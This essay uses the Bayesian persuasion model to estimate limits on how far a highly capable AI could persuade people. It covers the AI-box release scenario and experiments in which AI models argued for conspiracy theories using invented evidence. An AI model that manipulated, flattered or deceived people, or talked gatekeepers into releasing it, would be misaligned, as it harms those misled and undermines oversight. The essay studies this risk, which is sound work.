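The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far even a perfect persuader could get with a target who can't be deceived. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially think there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely.

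The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must report the outcome honestly. The judge knows exactly what the prosecutor did and why.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. The table shows what happens to 300 defendants, of whom 90 are guilty. The last row is for a judge who convicts only when she is at least 90% sure of guilt.

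| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 90 | 0 of 210 | 0% |
| Reveals the whole truth | 90 of 90 | 0 of 210 | 30% |
| Best for the prosecutor, judge needs 50% | 90 of 90 | 90 of 210 | 60% |
| Best for the prosecutor, judge needs 90% | 90 of 90 | 10 of 210 | 33% |

In the third row, the judge knows that half of the people the investigation points to are innocent. She convicts them all because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she sides with the prosecutor when guilt and innocence are equally likely. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

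No investigation can do better than this. Call the judge's starting belief p, the belief at which she convicts t, and the share of cases in which she convicts q. A judge who handles probabilities correctly may become more or less sure in any one case, but over all the possible outcomes her final beliefs must average p. If they averaged more, she would know in advance that the evidence was going to make her more confident, and she ought to be more confident already. When she convicts, her belief is at least t, and when she acquits it is at least 0. So

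p ≥ q × t + (1 − q) × 0, which gives q ≤ p / t.

The limit is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% for the judge who needs 50%, and 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, for the judge who needs 90%. The second judge convicts only slightly more often than she would if she knew the whole truth, so a high standard of proof leaves the prosecutor little to gain.

The persuader's intelligence doesn't appear in the formula, because the prosecutor already makes the best possible choice. A prosecutor a million times more intelligent would still win a conviction 60% of the time. Spreading the evidence over many meetings wouldn't help him either, since the judge's final beliefs must still average 30%. He can't control that average, but he can make her belief end up just above the threshold for conviction as often as possible.

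The judge would be right 70% of the time if she acquitted everyone, and she is also right 70% of the time with the prosecutor's favourite investigation. She is therefore no worse off, but the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the evidence.

In the AI-box game, the limit means that a gatekeeper who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that release is safe, and requires 90% confidence before agreeing to it, should let the AI out at most about 1.1% of the time (0.01 / 0.9). That is a low rate for one gatekeeper, but it allows an average of up to 11 releases per thousand gatekeepers, and an AI that talks to millions of people might need only one of them to agree.

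### A judge who trusts the prosecutor

The limit disappears if the judge misunderstands the prosecutor. Suppose she thinks he reports the truth about every defendant, when he actually says "guilty" every time. She then convicts all 300 defendants. A 90% standard of proof doesn't help, because she is certain that each one is guilty.

If the judge knows that the prosecutor always says "guilty", she learns nothing from the word. She still puts the chance of guilt at 30% and acquits everyone. Lying therefore gives the prosecutor the best possible result or the worst, depending entirely on what the judge thinks he is doing.

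Partial suspicion works less well than one might hope. Suppose the judge believes that the prosecutor accuses every guilty defendant and a fraction d of innocent ones. When he says "guilty", her belief rises to

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

With p at 0.3, this is at least 50% when d is at most 3/7. So a judge who suspects him of falsely accusing 40% of innocent people still convicts every defendant. At the 90% standard, she stops believing him once she suspects him of falsely accusing more than about 5% (1/21) of innocent people. A little doubt about the persuader doesn't change this judge's verdicts unless she also demands strong evidence.

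So greater ability helps the persuader mainly by keeping the target from understanding what he is doing. A cleverer prosecutor might hide his motives better, or choose a biased investigation that looks fair. But the judge doesn't need to be as clever as he is to resist him, because she can distrust someone whose argument she can't answer, as most people do with a good salesman.

Cegłowski describes a version of this defence from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. As a young man, Alexander read alternative histories by cranks and found each one completely convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing too. Since they contradicted each other, he concluded that he couldn't trust his own judgement of such arguments. This makes sense in terms of probability, because if a persuader could make an equally good case for a claim whether or not it was true, hearing the case is no evidence for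 it. This will happen more often with more able persuaders.

A target who ignores a persuader completely also loses any good advice the persuader gives. A judge who ignores the prosecutor can't learn from him when he is right, and someone who ignored every argument from a very able AI would miss a lot that was true and useful.

### What the model leaves out

The judge in this model is a perfect reasoner who shares the prosecutor's starting belief, knows what the prosecutor investigated and can't be bribed or threatened. The prosecutor must report honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that honest reporting is a reasonable approximation in some settings. For example, American prosecutors have to disclose evidence that helps the defence, and medical researchers have to register drug trials before starting them.

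A persuader who can lie is more worrying. Eric Neyman points this out in an answer to Tadepalli's *Bayesian Persuasion?* (2022), a question about using the model to study AI. He says the model assumes the AI tells the truth, and that getting it to do so is the harder problem. However, Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication, including ones that allow lying. So p / t remains the upper limit, provided the target reasons correctly and understands what the persuader is doing.

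In his answer to the same question, Charlie Steiner points out that an AI might get the judge to do something other than weigh evidence, which seems to me the more serious problem. It might frighten or flatter her, or befriend her over several months. Linch also counts changing what people want, or who they think they are, as persuasion. In the model, an AI that talked the judge into lowering her standard from 90% to 50% would raise the limit from 33% to 60% without changing her beliefs about the evidence. The model also uses a fixed list of possibilities, whereas a real persuader can suggest explanations the target had never considered.

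In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, researchers used the model to test and train AI. One language model argued for a claim taken from collections of human debates, and scored points when the stance of a second language model, the target, moved towards the claim. Training on this score made a language model with 3 billion parameters about as persuasive as much larger ones. It also became more persuasive to targets it hadn't trained with. Forty-five people reviewed 149 of the target's conversations and judged its changes of view broadly reasonable in direction and size.

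That doesn't make the target a perfect judge. In the tests, the target was a model with 8 billion parameters, reading ordinary arguments from a persuader that was free to mislead it. A persuader could score well by choosing evidence cleverly, as the prosecutor does, or because the target took one-sided arguments at face value. The p / t limit would apply only to the first kind of success.

### Do real people allow for the persuader's motives?

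The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that people often fail to. Participants each chose a theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. They had warned participants that some information might be inaccurate, but not that the AI had been instructed to take one side. In three of the four studies, they also allowed the AI to invent evidence.

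| AI | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The participants moved towards whichever side the AI took. If they had been like the judge, the AI could not have raised their average belief in theories that are mostly false. Some would have become more convinced and others less, and real evidence should have lowered the average.

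The model was still far from controlling what people believed. With the first version of GPT-4o, only 8% of the people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 16% of those who heard the case against. All of them had started out unsure, so the experiment can't show how firm disbelievers would respond.

The newer models had larger effects than GPT-4o, but this may not mean that ability brings control. They also wrote two to three times as much, and the participants in that study were younger on average than those who talked to GPT-4o in the first two. Much also depends on the developer. When the fourth new model, GPT-5.2, was told to promote the theories, it usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

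Corrections worked well. After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably misled them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the first AI's false claims one by one. In the first study, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended up about 6 points lower than before the experiment. People weren't just following whichever AI spoke last, because in the fourth study, those who had heard the case *against* a theory kept their new view after a corrective conversation. However, the corrections came immediately, while most people misled by a manipulator never get one. The researchers also revealed the deception and rebutted the claims together, so it isn't clear which of the two lowered belief.

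Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much less effective at promoting the theories. In about 15% of conversations it stopped promoting the theory and argued against it, apparently because it couldn't make an honest case. In the rest, it raised belief 64% as much as standard GPT-4o had. By a rough calculation, the instruction cut the average rise in belief from about 12 points to 4. It had no detectable effect on how well GPT-4o argued against the theories.

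The effect that remained is what one would expect from the honest prosecutor. An AI can choose true facts that suggest a conspiracy and leave out the ones that explain them, so fact-checking each claim would miss much of the problem. Outright lies made surprisingly little difference in the fourth study. Claude raised belief the most, even though a smaller share of its claims in support of the theories were false (about 41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini).

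People were more careful about what they said in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After an AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, that share rose by only about 9 points, and neither rise was quite statistically significant. Believing something and being willing to act on it seem to be partly separate, though the study measured only what people intended to do.

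Telling people about the persuader's motives may not protect them. In a follow-up that Nautilus describes, participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, and the researchers told them to try to convert it in return. The AI persuaded them just as well. But it was arguing for the truth, and it is reasonable to accept good evidence from someone who wants to win. The experiment on unreliable advisers is more worrying, because many of the students followed an adviser that they themselves considered unreliable.

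Differences between people also suggest that trust matters. In an exploratory analysis of all four studies, Costello and colleagues estimated how much each person's belief in a theory would differ depending on whether the AI argued for or against it. This gap was about 5 points wider for each standard deviation increase in trust in AI. It was about 4 points narrower for each standard deviation increase in how often people used AI, perhaps because regular users had seen it make more mistakes. Education narrowed the gap by less than 2 points, and the researchers didn't measure intelligence. A direct test of the role of trust would be to tell half of the participants that a coin toss had decided which side the AI would argue, then check whether it still persuaded them.
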